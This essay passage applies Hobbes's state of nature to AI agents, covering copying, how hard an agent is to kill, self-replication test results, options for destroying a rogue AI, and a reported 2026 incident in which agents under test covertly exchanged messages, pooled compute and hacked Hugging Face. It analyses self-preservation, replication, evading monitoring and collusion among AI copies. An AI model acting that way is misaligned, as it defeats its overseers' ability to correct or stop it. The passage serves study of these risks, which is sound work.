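A more serious doubt is that strength can accumulate. In the farmers' case, fighting effort doesn't carry over from one year to the next. Papazyan (2026) instead models power as an asset that families build up over generations and that makes them more likely to win conflicts over resources. In this model, a society can approach equality, rule by a few or dictatorship, depending on the conditions. But in large societies where nothing checks the competition, power and resources generally end up in a few hands. Much of an AI agent's strength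 would be an asset of this kind, because chips and weights can outlast the fight in which they are used.

Hausken reaches a more hopeful result by modeling the individual members of each group. When a group fights, each member shares in the gains but would rather leave the danger to someone else. With this incentive included, anarchy is stable even when decisiveness is well above 1 and each member needs a high income, although it becomes easier to upset as decisiveness rises. The result is encouraging for human groups, whose members do shirk. It may not apply to a group of AI instances that all pursue one goal, since none of them would have a private reason to avoid the danger.

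### What makes a conflict decisive

Decisiveness depends largely on how well the weaker side can defend itself. On the western front in the First World War, trenches and machine guns could limit an army with more men and shells to gains of only a few miles. In the Second World War, tanks and aircraft let an army break through at one point and then destroy much of the opposing force. Mountains, walls and long distances tend to lower decisiveness, while weapons that destroy a defender before it can respond tend to raise it.

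Much of the conflict between AI agents would presumably take place over computer networks. A fight over a single machine can be all or nothing, because an intruder with administrator rights controls everything on it. One flaw may also let an attacker into every machine that runs the same software, and the attacker can then use those machines in the next attack. These facts suggest high decisiveness.

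But networks also help the defender in ways a battlefield does not. An attacker who uses a flaw often reveals it, and everyone else can then repair it. Owners can restore a damaged system from a backup or disconnect it, and they can search their own software for flaws with the same tools the attacker uses. Decisiveness therefore probably varies with how people build the systems. It should be low among agents that run on varied software with good backups, and high among agents that all depend on the same few programs.

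The shape of the contest matters too. The lecture notes describe a second formula, which depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma (F_1 - F_2)}}.$$

Here γ measures decisiveness. If γ is 1, a party with 2 units of effort has an 88% chance of beating a party with none, and a party with 102 units has the same chance of beating one with 100. Under the ratio formula with m = 1, the party with 102 units would win only 50.5% of the time. So if conflicts between agents followed the difference formula, a 2% lead would become more dangerous as both sides grew. Two agents could double their compute every year and keep the same percentage gap, yet the larger one's victory could go from uncertain to nearly certain.

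### The jungle, where any advantage is enough

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein consider the extreme case in *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), which the economist Joshua Gans later extended to self-improving AI. They rank agents by strength and let each one take whatever it wants from anyone weaker. Taking uses up no resources and always succeeds, so being 1% stronger is as good as being a thousand times stronger. The ratio formula approaches this result as m grows without limit.

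The jungle is still orderly. The strongest agent takes the goods it likes best, the next strongest chooses from what is left, and so on down the ranking. After that, nobody has a reason to take more from a weaker agent. The weak end up with something because each agent can use only a limited amount. That limit is plausible for food, but an AI agent might be able to use any amount of compute, and then the strongest would leave nothing for the others.

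Piccione and Rubinstein's model excludes alliances by assumption, and stealth cannot change the ranking of strength, so Hobbes's claim that everyone is vulnerable is false for the strongest agent. The model is a useful picture of anarchy without rough equality. It has order and no fighting, but the strongest agent's only reason to stop taking from others is that it has enough.

### Simulations of Hobbesian AI agents

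Two groups of experiments have put AI agents into a version of Hobbes's state of nature. In the earlier group, *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), an undergraduate thesis at Harvard, placed four learning programs on a grid of sixteen squares, where they took turns to move and claimed the squares they crossed. On its turn, a program earned one point for each square it held. It earned 10 more for moving onto another program's territory, and that other program lost 25. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation.

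Ordinary Q-learners kept invading each other, and their scores improved only slowly and unevenly. Long added three features inspired by Hobbes. Whatever one program learned from a move, the other three learned too. The programs voted at regular intervals on whether to defer to a sovereign, and the majority's decision bound them all. The sovereign rewarded every program when a vote succeeded, but when a vote failed, the ones that voted to defer lost points. In three runs of 250,000 moves, invasions among these programs fell to zero.

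Part of this result comes from the rules. After a successful vote, deferring was the only legal move until the next vote, so the programs could not invade. They learned to vote for a sovereign that rewarded them for it. The sovereign was part of the game's rules, so no program could overpower it or take its place. Long suggests that later work make it a separate agent.

The game also left out differences in strength. An invasion always succeeded, whoever attempted it, and a program that lost points kept playing. Long argues that equality is plausible for AI because every instance of an agent can run the same code and differ from the others only in experience, position and luck. That is a fair comparison of single instances, but his game never let a program copy itself, so it cannot show whether the parties would stay equal if one of them could become a hundred instances.

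In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied nine agents run by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model long since surpassed by newer ones. Each agent began with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate one unit of food a day. Every day it could farm, trade, give something away or rob another agent. The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. If it conceded, the robber became its permanent superior, who could take its goods at will but was expected to protect it from others.

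In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent eventually came under a single ruler. Across 85 runs with various settings, robberies fell from 39% of all actions before a single ruler emerged to 4% afterward, and robberies that the victim resisted fell from 31% to 1%. Farming and trade increased, but no agent ever gave anything away.

Dai and colleagues see this as a close match with Hobbes, but they wrote much of his theory into the agents' instructions. They told the agents to be self-centred, distrust strangers and value glory, and mentioned robbery as a way to get food at the beginning. The rules also made a single ruler likely, because the number of independent agents could fall but never rise. An agent that conceded could never regain its independence, and if its superior conceded to another agent, it came under that agent too. Subordinates also could not refuse a superior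 who robbed them, which accounts for some of the drop in resistance.

The outcome also depended on some settings. Agents that remembered only the previous day took more than 90 days on average to unite under a ruler, compared with 21 days in one standard run. When the researchers restricted GPT-3.5 to its more probable responses, the agents did nothing but rob and resist. These results make it hard to conclude that self-interested agents would generally reach peace.

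Dai and colleagues built rough equality into their simulation. They drew each agent's strength from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and decided fights by the difference formula with γ at 1. An agent one standard deviation above the mean would beat one equally far below it about 60% of the time, and the strongest of nine agents would typically beat the weakest only about 64% of the time. The researchers kept the range narrow so that one agent would not dominate and end the simulation early. They also tried other spreads of strength, and most of the correlations they found between such settings and the agents' behaviour were weak.

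An agent that lost a fight gave up food or land and some of its status but survived, and no agent could copy itself. The simulation therefore shows similar agents submitting to a ruler under rules that made submission permanent. It does not show them keeping the peace without a ruler, or what they would do if a winner could use captured land to make more agents.

Later simulations are much larger. AgentSociety (2025), which Dai and colleagues cite, models more than ten thousand agents, but its subjects include political polarisation and universal basic income. A test of the bounded-growth claim would need agents that can use what they win to become stronger, and differences in strength large enough for one agent to win outright. Dai and colleagues chose their standard settings to avoid that outcome.

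## Copying and whether an AI agent can be killed

In his vulnerability claim, that others can kill any agent, Hobbes takes the meaning of "kill" for granted. When a person dies, their body stops working, and their memories and exact set of goals are lost at the same time. An AI agent can lose these things separately. An attacker can stop the running program without altering the file it runs from, or leave the program running and change its goals. So the vulnerability claim could be true of an AI agent in one sense of "kill" and false in another.

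### Stopping, deleting and changing an agent

Stopping one instance is the easiest thing to do to an AI agent. The travel company with 2,000 instances would lose only that instance's context, such as a half-finished negotiation with a hotel, and could start a replacement almost immediately. If the old instance kept notes, the new one can read them and continue, so very little is lost.

Deleting every copy of the weights is closer to death, because nobody can then restart the agent. But if one backup is missed, anyone who finds it could restart the agent. Complete deletion is probably impossible for models whose developers have published the weights, since people around the world have downloaded them.

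However, an agent's file does nothing without compute. It can sit on a disk for years and then run exactly as before, a state between life and death that has no human equivalent. Keeping an agent away from hardware makes it harmless without destroying it, but only for as long as someone keeps it away.

Changing an agent's goals leaves it running, with most of its abilities intact. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an owner might want to do this because a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. Such a change can be worse for the original goal than deletion, because the agent may now use the same skills against it. A company that runs all its instances from one file can change them all with one update, but it cannot change a copy on somebody else's machine.

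### Which of these an agent has reason to fear

An agent has reason to fear an event, in the sense that matters here, if the event would lower its expected utility.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself. A chess-playing robot, for example, cannot win games while it is switched off. It also has reason to keep its goal from being changed, since it would win fewer games if it stopped trying to win. Salib and Goldstein likewise expect a capable AI to resist shutdown and reprogramming, because either would keep it from achieving its goal.

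Copying can reduce an AI agent's fear of being destroyed without reducing its fear of having its goal changed. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that software able to duplicate itself need not put much value on the survival of any particular copy. Another copy can pursue the same goal. But if someone changes the goal in every copy, no copy is left to pursue the original goal.

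Suppose an instance cares only about whether some goal G comes about, and assigns it a value u(G). What it loses by being stopped is

$$L = u(G)\,\bigl[P(G \mid \text{it keeps running}) - P(G \mid \text{it stops})\bigr].$$

The difference in brackets is close to zero for one of 2,000 instances doing interchangeable work, larger for an instance that has information the others lack, and largest for the last copy in existence. An agent like this could send an instance on a task that will certainly destroy it, if the task helps the goal enough. Hobbes thought people could not bind themselves in this way. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, he says a promise not to defend oneself against force is always void.

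All of this assumes that an instance does not care about its own survival for its own sake. Suppose instead that it places value *a* on its own continued running and value *b* on the survival of at least one copy, itself included. It then loses *a* if someone stops it while other copies survive, and *a* + *b* if no copy survives.

If a is zero, the instance has no reason to fear its own end as long as another copy remains, so Hobbes's fear of death applies only to the loss of all the copies. If b is zero, the instance is in much the same position as a human, or perhaps a worse one, since whoever controls its machine can stop it in a moment. The survival of a thousand copies would not comfort it, and they might even threaten it because they need the same compute. Hobbes's premise would describe such instances very well, because they have the same abilities and each can lose everything at the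 hands of another.

An agent made of instances like that would also be easier to destroy as a whole. An attacker could threaten to delete one instance unless it revealed where the others were running, and the instance would have reason to comply. If a is zero, the threat would not work.

Hobbes's argument depends on what the agent acts to protect, which its training and instructions have shaped. Developers could train two equally capable models with opposite attitudes to their copies. The argument doesn't require settling whether a person should regard the survival of a perfect copy as her own, a question on which philosophers disagree.

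If an agent treats its copies as substitutes, both arguments Hobbes built on equality become weaker. The agent has less reason to attack out of distrust or to seek peace out of fear, because a surprise attack on one of its machines would not destroy it. Its opponents also gain less by striking first, since a successful strike would not eliminate it permanently. The agents could still fight over chips or electricity, and they would lose some of both in a long fight. Without the fear of death, they would have only something like Hobbes's other motive for peace, the desire for a comfortable life, and whether it was enough would depend on how much they lost by fighting.

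### How many copies make an agent safe

Suppose an agent keeps copies at n sites and an attacker destroys each site with probability p. If what happens at one site has no bearing on what happens at the others, the attacker destroys all of them with probability

$$P(\text{all destroyed}) = p^{\,n}.$$

If p is 0.9, which describes a formidable attacker, an agent with one copy has a 10% chance of surviving. The attacker has about a 35% chance of destroying all the copies if there are ten, and a 0.5% chance if there are fifty. An even stronger attacker, with p = 0.99, destroys all fifty about 60% of the time. The agent then needs 459 copies to bring the risk below 1%, compared with 44 at p = 0.9. But even 459 may not be many if copying takes few resources.

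The trouble with this calculation is the assumption that the sites are independent. Identical copies have identical flaws, so an attack that works against one will probably work against the rest. They may also run on chips from the same supplier, in buildings on the same power grid. If c is the probability that some shared cause destroys every copy, the risk becomes

$$P(\text{all destroyed}) = c + (1-c)\,p^{\,n}.$$

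The table compares independent sites with sites that also face a 20% chance of a shared disaster, with p at 0.9 throughout.

| Sites | Risk of losing all, independent sites | Risk of losing all, with a 20% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 92% |
| 10 | 35% | 48% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 20.4% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 20.0% |

However many copies the agent makes, its risk never falls below 20%. Going from 50 sites to 100 gains it almost nothing.

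Shared causes can also be local. If fifty copies sit in five data centres, and whatever destroys a data centre destroys every copy inside it, then n is 5 and the risk is 59%, even with no danger common to all five. Parts of the internet are also geographically concentrated. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, cites an estimate that 50 to 70% of internet traffic in 2016 passed through one group of data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. Destroying those buildings would cut many copies off from each other, but it would delete only the ones inside.

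A risk that copying can't reduce matters even more when attacks recur. Hoekstra's strong man, Alpha, was doomed because each fight was as dangerous as the last. If an agent faces a 20% risk shared by all its copies in each of ten attacks, it has only about an 11% chance of surviving them all, however many copies it has. The vulnerability claim is then true of that agent.

The agent can reduce c by running on different software, spreading across regions and keeping some copies offline. Each of these measures has a drawback. An offline copy, for example, is safe from every network attack, but it can't run until somebody connects it. The agent could also vary the weights so that its copies did not all share the same flaws. But the more the copies differ, the less certain it is that they share the same goal, which is what makes one copy a substitute for another.

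Both formulas also treat an attack as a single event, after which nothing grows back. Suppose instead that each copy makes a new one every 9 days on average, while defenders find and remove each copy after 10 days on average. If b is the rate of copying and d the rate of removal, a standard result about populations that grow and shrink at random gives

$$P(\text{all copies eventually die out}) = \left(\frac{d}{b}\right)^{n} \quad \text{when } b > d,$$

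where n is the number of copies at the start. Here d/b is 0.9, so the familiar figures return: 35% for ten copies and 0.5% for fifty. Now let copying take 11 days instead of 9. Removal is then faster than copying, and the copies are certain to die out eventually, however many there are at the start. Defenders therefore don't have to find every copy at once. They have to remove copies faster than new ones appear, which makes the speed of replication as important as the number of copies.

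### What tests of self-replication have found

People routinely copy models, but it is harder for an agent to copy itself without their help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica has to include the weights, the surrounding software and anything else the model needs to run.

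The longest series of measurements comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its test suite, RepliBench, divides replication into skills such as obtaining weights, obtaining compute, getting a copy to run and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the suite's 20 evaluations. On those, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

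These are controlled, simplified versions of what an agent would have to do on the open internet, and AISI considered models unlikely to succeed there. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and compute, and worse at getting copies to run and keeping them running. In a real attempt, an agent would also have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four 13% of the time. AISI had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

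A success rate can also mislead because, as *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) points out, it does not capture uncontrolled proliferation. The paper proposes a score that is high only if an agent both replicates and uses more resources than it should. For the vulnerability claim, the most useful figure would be how long copies last once someone is trying to remove them, which success rates do not measure.

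In May 2026, the American group Palisade Research reported a test of the whole sequence on machines with deliberately planted security flaws. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) gives the results for two versions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The smaller version, which needs only one high-end graphics processor, installed a working copy of itself in 33% of attempts, and the larger did so in 19%. After one instruction, the smaller version spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was still working when the researchers stopped it.

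Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. A year earlier, the two companies' models had succeeded in 6% and 0%, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. But Claude and GPT were installing copies of Qwen instead of themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish their models' weights. This was not self-replication under the definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. If the researchers had deleted Claude's weights, the copies of Qwen would not have restored it.

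They might still have carried on with its task, though. If what an agent protects is a goal, any model that accepts the goal as an instruction can take its place, even a less capable one. An agent with unpublished weights could survive in this limited sense without obtaining those weights.

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether small models could spread through badly secured household devices, such as cheap television boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with under 30 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, could do the individual steps of replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a more capable model, completed it in a simplified test. Anthropic estimated that small models would be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving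 at the same rate.

The study's setup was considerably simplified. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the study, the complete run used imitation devices with no access checks, and Anthropic did not demonstrate a model spreading among real consumer devices. Replication was also slow. Just getting a small model to work on new hardware took 28 to 51 hours, and a larger one took 71 to 150.

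Two details of the study bear on how hard such an agent would be to kill. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself working on eight of nine types of hardware, so a defect in one type of device would not necessarily destroy every copy. When each generation left notes for the next, the success rate of this step rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, so what an instance learns can remain available after the instance and its context are gone.

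### What still stands in the way

The most basic barrier to an agent copying itself is lack of access to its weights, which the developers of the strongest models guard. This protection is temporary. AISI estimates that closed models lead those with published weights by four to eight months, so a published model with similar abilities usually follows within a year.

The file also needs hardware to run on. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not currently self-replicate, because it needs too much hardware. Smaller models need less, which is why the television boxes matter, but these models are also less able to work out what to do on their own.

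Large files also make copying easier to detect. One of the files in Palisade's test was about 119 gigabytes, and experts told Live Science that moving so much data through a monitored network would look suspicious. Palisade's test machines had no such monitoring.

An agent that rents hardware instead of breaking into it must pay and sometimes prove its identity. The models that AISI tested struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of TechCrunch reporting. A person willing to open accounts for the agent would remove much of this difficulty.

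Most of these barriers are lower inside an AI company, where the model weights are already together with the hardware and software needed to run them. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, told TechCrunch that unauthorised replication may be more likely there than on the open internet. He added that if an agent kept copies running on several systems, switching off the original might not stop it. Albeu reports that engineers have so far contained escaped agents by switching the models off.

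The vulnerability claim therefore still seems true of AI agents that act without human help, at least as of late 2026. They are vulnerable because of where their files are and what it costs to run them. People are vulnerable because nobody knows how to copy them, which is a more permanent reason.

### What it would cost humans to destroy an agent that had spread

In a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer assumes that these barriers have failed and an AI has gone rogue, meaning that it acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. In his scenario, the AI has spread around the world or is about to, can survive without human maintenance, and threatens people on a catastrophic scale. He examines three things the United States might do about it alone and at short notice.

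| Option | Why it might fail | What it would cost humans |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground | Buildings weaken the pulse, and nobody can be sure of the damage without trying it | Severe damage to power grids and communications, and possibly nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the internet | The network has too many alternative routes, and a shutdown contains the AI without deleting it | Disruption of finance, public safety, traffic control, industry and the armed forces |
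| Releasing other AI programs to use up its compute or delete it | The programs might lose to an opponent with fewer restrictions | A risk of unintended damage, or of losing control of these programs too |

Vermeer roughly estimates that it would take about 150 nuclear explosions to reach a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough electromagnetic pulse. To other nuclear powers, the explosions would look like the start of an attack on them. The damage might also hurt people more than the AI, because the AI could have shielded machines or backups, while people would have lost the electricity and computers they needed to fight it.

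Vermeer doubts that the internet could be shut down completely, though this option sounds milder. More than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables carry the traffic, but disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. One approach targets the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States, so it is the easiest part for the American government to reach. But that system exists mainly for people's convenience, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. With any of these methods, people would then have to hunt down the remaining copies of the AI without the internet.

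Vermeer thinks the AI programs are more likely to work, although nobody has built them. One advantage is that their owners could give them whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for compute. But the independence a program would need to beat a rogue AI may also make it hard to control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread, and that prevention matters most. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, but these could be enough while the copies are still in a few known places.

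The nuclear explosions and the internet shutdown are attempts to create the shared cause in the formula above. People can try to raise c because the AI depends on power grids and networks, but people depend on them too. Hobbes's weak man may die trying to kill someone with a knife, but he does not have to destroy infrastructure that he and his neighbors need.

This also limits what a threat to destroy the AI could achieve. People would make such a sacrifice only to prevent something worse, so an AI that took a little at a time could reasonably expect them not to carry out the threat. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) goes further and warns that a rogue AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten". That is plausible if the only threat is destruction, but an agent that expects to survive an attack can still lose most of what it uses to pursue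 its goals.

Anthropic's study estimates that a network of hijacked household devices, such as television boxes, could hold about 133,000 copies of a small model, according to Centrum.cz. The devices' combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 H100 chips, or roughly one chip for every 3,300 copies. Large AI data centres contain tens of thousands of these chips. Defenders might never find all the copies, but an agent driven out of a data centre and onto such devices would lose nearly all its computing power.

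Institutions are the closest human beings have come to this kind of survival. Hobbes says in chapter 19 of *Leviathan* that because rulers die, a state needs rules of succession to give it an "Artificiall Eternity of life". A state can survive the murder of its king, much as an AI agent can survive the loss of an instance. But the new king is a different person, with his own body to protect and his own ideas about what the old king wanted. A new instance of the same model starts from the same weights, and it can start before the old one is gone.

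## Copies as allies and the pooling of computing power

The confederate claim is that nobody survives without allies who are free to refuse. For example, a state that loses its soldiers has to find new ones, and the people it asks may refuse. AI agents are a problem for this claim because an agent with spare compute can start more instances of itself instead of recruiting others.

In Hobbes's argument, the need for allies restrains people in two ways. The weak can combine against anyone who becomes dangerously strong, and they can shut out anyone who breaks his agreements, which is Hobbes's answer to the Foole. Copying weakens both checks, because an agent can make its own allies and a new copy has no past for others to judge.

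### Making allies instead of finding them

Suppose one agent runs 500 instances and ten smaller agents run 100 each. If six of the ten join forces, they outnumber the large agent by 600 to 500. But if the large agent then obtains enough compute for another 600 instances, it has 1,100, more than the 1,000 that all ten smaller agents have together. It needs only the hardware to do this, whereas a human leader who wanted 600 more fighters would have to win them over, perhaps from his enemies, and they could desert him later.

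Copying also makes a bad reputation less harmful to an agent. A farmer who cheats his neighbour may find nobody willing to guard his next harvest, but an agent that cheats a trading partner can start twenty instances of itself to guard its machines. Whether those instances can refuse depends on their training and instructions, but an agent is unlikely to create allies that would probably desert it.

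Still, a copy is a limited ally, because it has the same skills and blind spots as the original and brings no chips or electricity with it. It can't replace a broken cooling pump unless somebody has connected it to a robot. An agent with a thousand copies still depends on whoever supplies its machines and power. Copying therefore reduces an agent's need for other people's labour much more than its need for their property.

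### Cheap identities

Reputation works only if people can recognise a cheat when they meet him again. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when they can't, as on the internet, where a person can drop one name and return under another. In their model, many players with finite lives meet repeatedly at random. The players can change their identities and occasionally make mistakes.

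Friedman and Resnick found that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with established reputations. They proved that no other equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour, sustains significantly more cooperation.

The numbers from Bush's raiding game show why newcomers have to suffer. Mutual respect is worth 3 to each party, while a lone raider gets 4 and the victim 0. If everyone welcomes newcomers, a party can raid, change its name and go back to earning 3 in the next round, so raiding always pays. Suppose instead that every newcomer must let an established party raid it once. A raider who changes names then gets 0 in the next round, so respect pays when

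$$3 + 3\delta \;\ge\; 4 + 0, \quad \text{that is, when } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{3},$$

where δ is again the weight a party gives to the next round. Honest newcomers lose just as much as returning cheats, because nobody can tell them apart.

Copies could let an agent avoid part of this loss. A person has to pay her dues to somebody else, but an agent could have a new instance pay its dues to one of its own established instances. In that round the newcomer gets 0 and the established instance gets 4, so the agent loses only 2 compared with the 6 they would have earned by respecting each other. Honesty is then worthwhile only if δ is at least 1/2. If the dues were a simple payment, the agent would lose nothing, since it would be paying itself. Its instances could also vouch for each other to strangers.

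However, others can judge a new copy by what other instances of the same model have done, if they can reliably check which weights it runs on. One betrayal might then ruin the reputation of 2,000 instances, a heavier punishment than a human cheat faces. But judging a copy this way assumes that the weights determine how it behaves, and the same model may keep its agreements under one set of instructions and break them under another.

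### How many copies an agent could run

The number of instances an agent can run depends on its hardware. Language models produce text in tokens, which are short pieces that average somewhat less than a word. As a rule of thumb, each token takes two arithmetic operations for every active parameter, meaning every number in the weights that the model uses for that token. This gives

$$N = \frac{C\,u}{2\,P\,s},$$

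where N is the number of instances, C is the number of operations per second that the chips can perform, u is the fraction of this capacity that the agent can use in practice, P is the number of active parameters and s is the number of tokens each instance produces per second.

Take 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. If the agent can use 20% of their capacity, has 50 billion active parameters and produces 50 tokens per second in each instance, then

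$$N = \frac{10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 0.2}{2 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times 50} = 4{,}000{,}000.$$

This comes to 40 instances per chip, each writing much faster than a person can read.

The calculation leaves out memory, which may be the tighter limit. Every instance needs memory for its own context, and the weights take up space too. On chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, 40 instances would have less than 2 gigabytes each. If a long task needed 10 gigabytes per instance, the 100,000 chips could hold fewer than 800,000 instances. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to read long documents, which lowers the number further. Waiting raises the number, because an instance uses hardly any operations while it waits for a website to respond.

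Copying a model doesn't enable it to do jobs it couldn't do before, so four million instances are not necessarily worth four million workers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei describes a more capable system. He expects that the resources used to train it could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this number of instances matches the projected size of computer clusters by about 2027.

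Holden Karnofsky published an older and much larger estimate in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagined that an AI with roughly human abilities would arrive around 2036. He assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second, so

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}.$$

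The compute that trained the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky compared this with 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He assumed that each copy needs twenty times as many operations per second as in the calculation above, but he also assumed about 1,600 times as much usable compute.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a worldwide total, based on data the research group Epoch AI published in January 2026. Under the same assumptions as for the 100,000 chips, 15 million H100s could run about 600 million instances. That matches the number Karnofsky imagined, but running them would take every AI chip on Earth, and they might not have the human-level abilities he assumed.

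### Whether copies stay on the same side

Large numbers make an agent strong only if its copies work together. Karnofsky assumed they would, for the sake of argument. In Cold Takes, he considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will keep each other in check. He replies that this doesn't help people if the AIs side with each other, because then their total number and resources are what matter. This is a good answer if the AIs do side with each other, but we can't tell from their number whether they will.

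Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives reasons to expect copies to stay allied. His subject is brain emulations, which are programs that would imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do its work. By a superorganism he means a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. His argument has roughly these steps:

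1. Copies of one saved emulation begin with the same motives and loyalties.
2. Whoever makes the copies can test those loyalties thoroughly, for example by putting copies in staged situations and observing their software.
3. Experience might change a copy's values, but its members can agree to be deleted after a limited time, before this happens.
4. Fresh copies of the saved emulation replace them.
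5. The group can therefore have any number of members with the same stable motives, and they can work together without any law to hold them to it.

Shulman also thinks competition would favour such groups. A superorganism could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for an hour, delete it and start a fresh one. Emulations that cared about their survival would refuse to work this way. If competition pushed wages down to the cost of the hardware, those emulations might no longer be able to afford the machines they run on.

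He gives an example of a war between two powers. Each has weapons that could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. People who care about their own lives have a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism would treat these deaths like the deletions it makes every day. It would quickly replace its members, using the spoils of war to build new hardware, so the fear of violent death that Hobbes describes would not restrain it.

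The same willingness to be deleted could also help superorganisms keep agreements with each other. Shulman suggests joint inspection teams of copies from each side. Any member could alert the outside world to a violation, and all messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. The inspectors would regularly return to an earlier saved state, losing what they had learned. A country could then let them in without much fear that the other side would use their knowledge to attack it.

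Instances of today's models already resemble Shulman's short-lived workers in that they start from fixed weights and often end with their task. But their shared weights do not give them a common goal the way a saved person's settled loyalties would, because much of what an instance pursues comes from its instructions. If a hotel used the same model as the travel company with 2,000 instances, two copies could bargain against each other over the price of a room, and their identical weights would not require either to give way.

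Long tasks can also make instances diverge, because each one sees different things and may keep different notes. Deleting the instances prevents this but also discards what they have learned. If the agent saves their notes, it risks passing on whatever changed their behaviour. The more an agent's work depends on experience, the harder Shulman's method is to follow.

Salib and Goldstein model conflict between humans and AIs as a two-player game. This is a fair simplification if the AIs coordinate so closely that they act as one decision-maker. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, made a similar simplification in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of one to three models, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Both simplifications are much less accurate if copies of one model work for rival employers and pursue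 those employers' goals.

There are also cases in between. Suppose an instance gives weight w to a goal it shares with all the others and weight 1 − w to its own task. By helping the group, it would give up a probability p of completing its task and raise the probability of reaching the shared goal by g. Helping is the better choice when

$$w\,g \;>\; (1-w)\,p.$$

In Shulman's superorganism w is 1, so members make the sacrifice for any gain at all. If w is 0.1 and the instance has a 50% chance of completing its own task, no gain is enough, because g would have to exceed 4.5 and a probability can't rise by more than 1. But if the instance's chance of completing its task has dropped to 1%, it should help for any gain of more than 9 percentage points. Even instances that care mostly about their own tasks may therefore act like members of a superorganism once those tasks look hopeless.

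### How agents worked together in July 2026

Something like this happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. METR, an outside evaluation group, spent six days at OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

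The agents came from more than one model, although a single internal model carried out most of the attack. Some looked for weaknesses while others organised the work. They offered their skills in return for help, and agents that OpenAI had given the same task formed teams. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they pooled work and computing power from runs that should have been separate. METR thinks the group reached some results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone.

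This resembles the cooperation of Hobbes's confederates, who need each other and trade favours, but some agents also risked failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn something. According to METR, the organisers looked for volunteers among agents that had nearly used up their budgets. They also pressured agents that believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, several of which agreed only reluctantly. Another agent prepared a risky experiment but cancelled it because it judged the danger to its own task too great for what the group would gain.

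This looks more like the case where w is small than like a superorganism, whose members would not need persuading. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents seem to have given some weight to the group and rather more to their own tasks.

They were also free to refuse, and a few did. OpenAI reports that some agents saw what the others were doing, called it unethical and stayed out. Others objected to particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined in.

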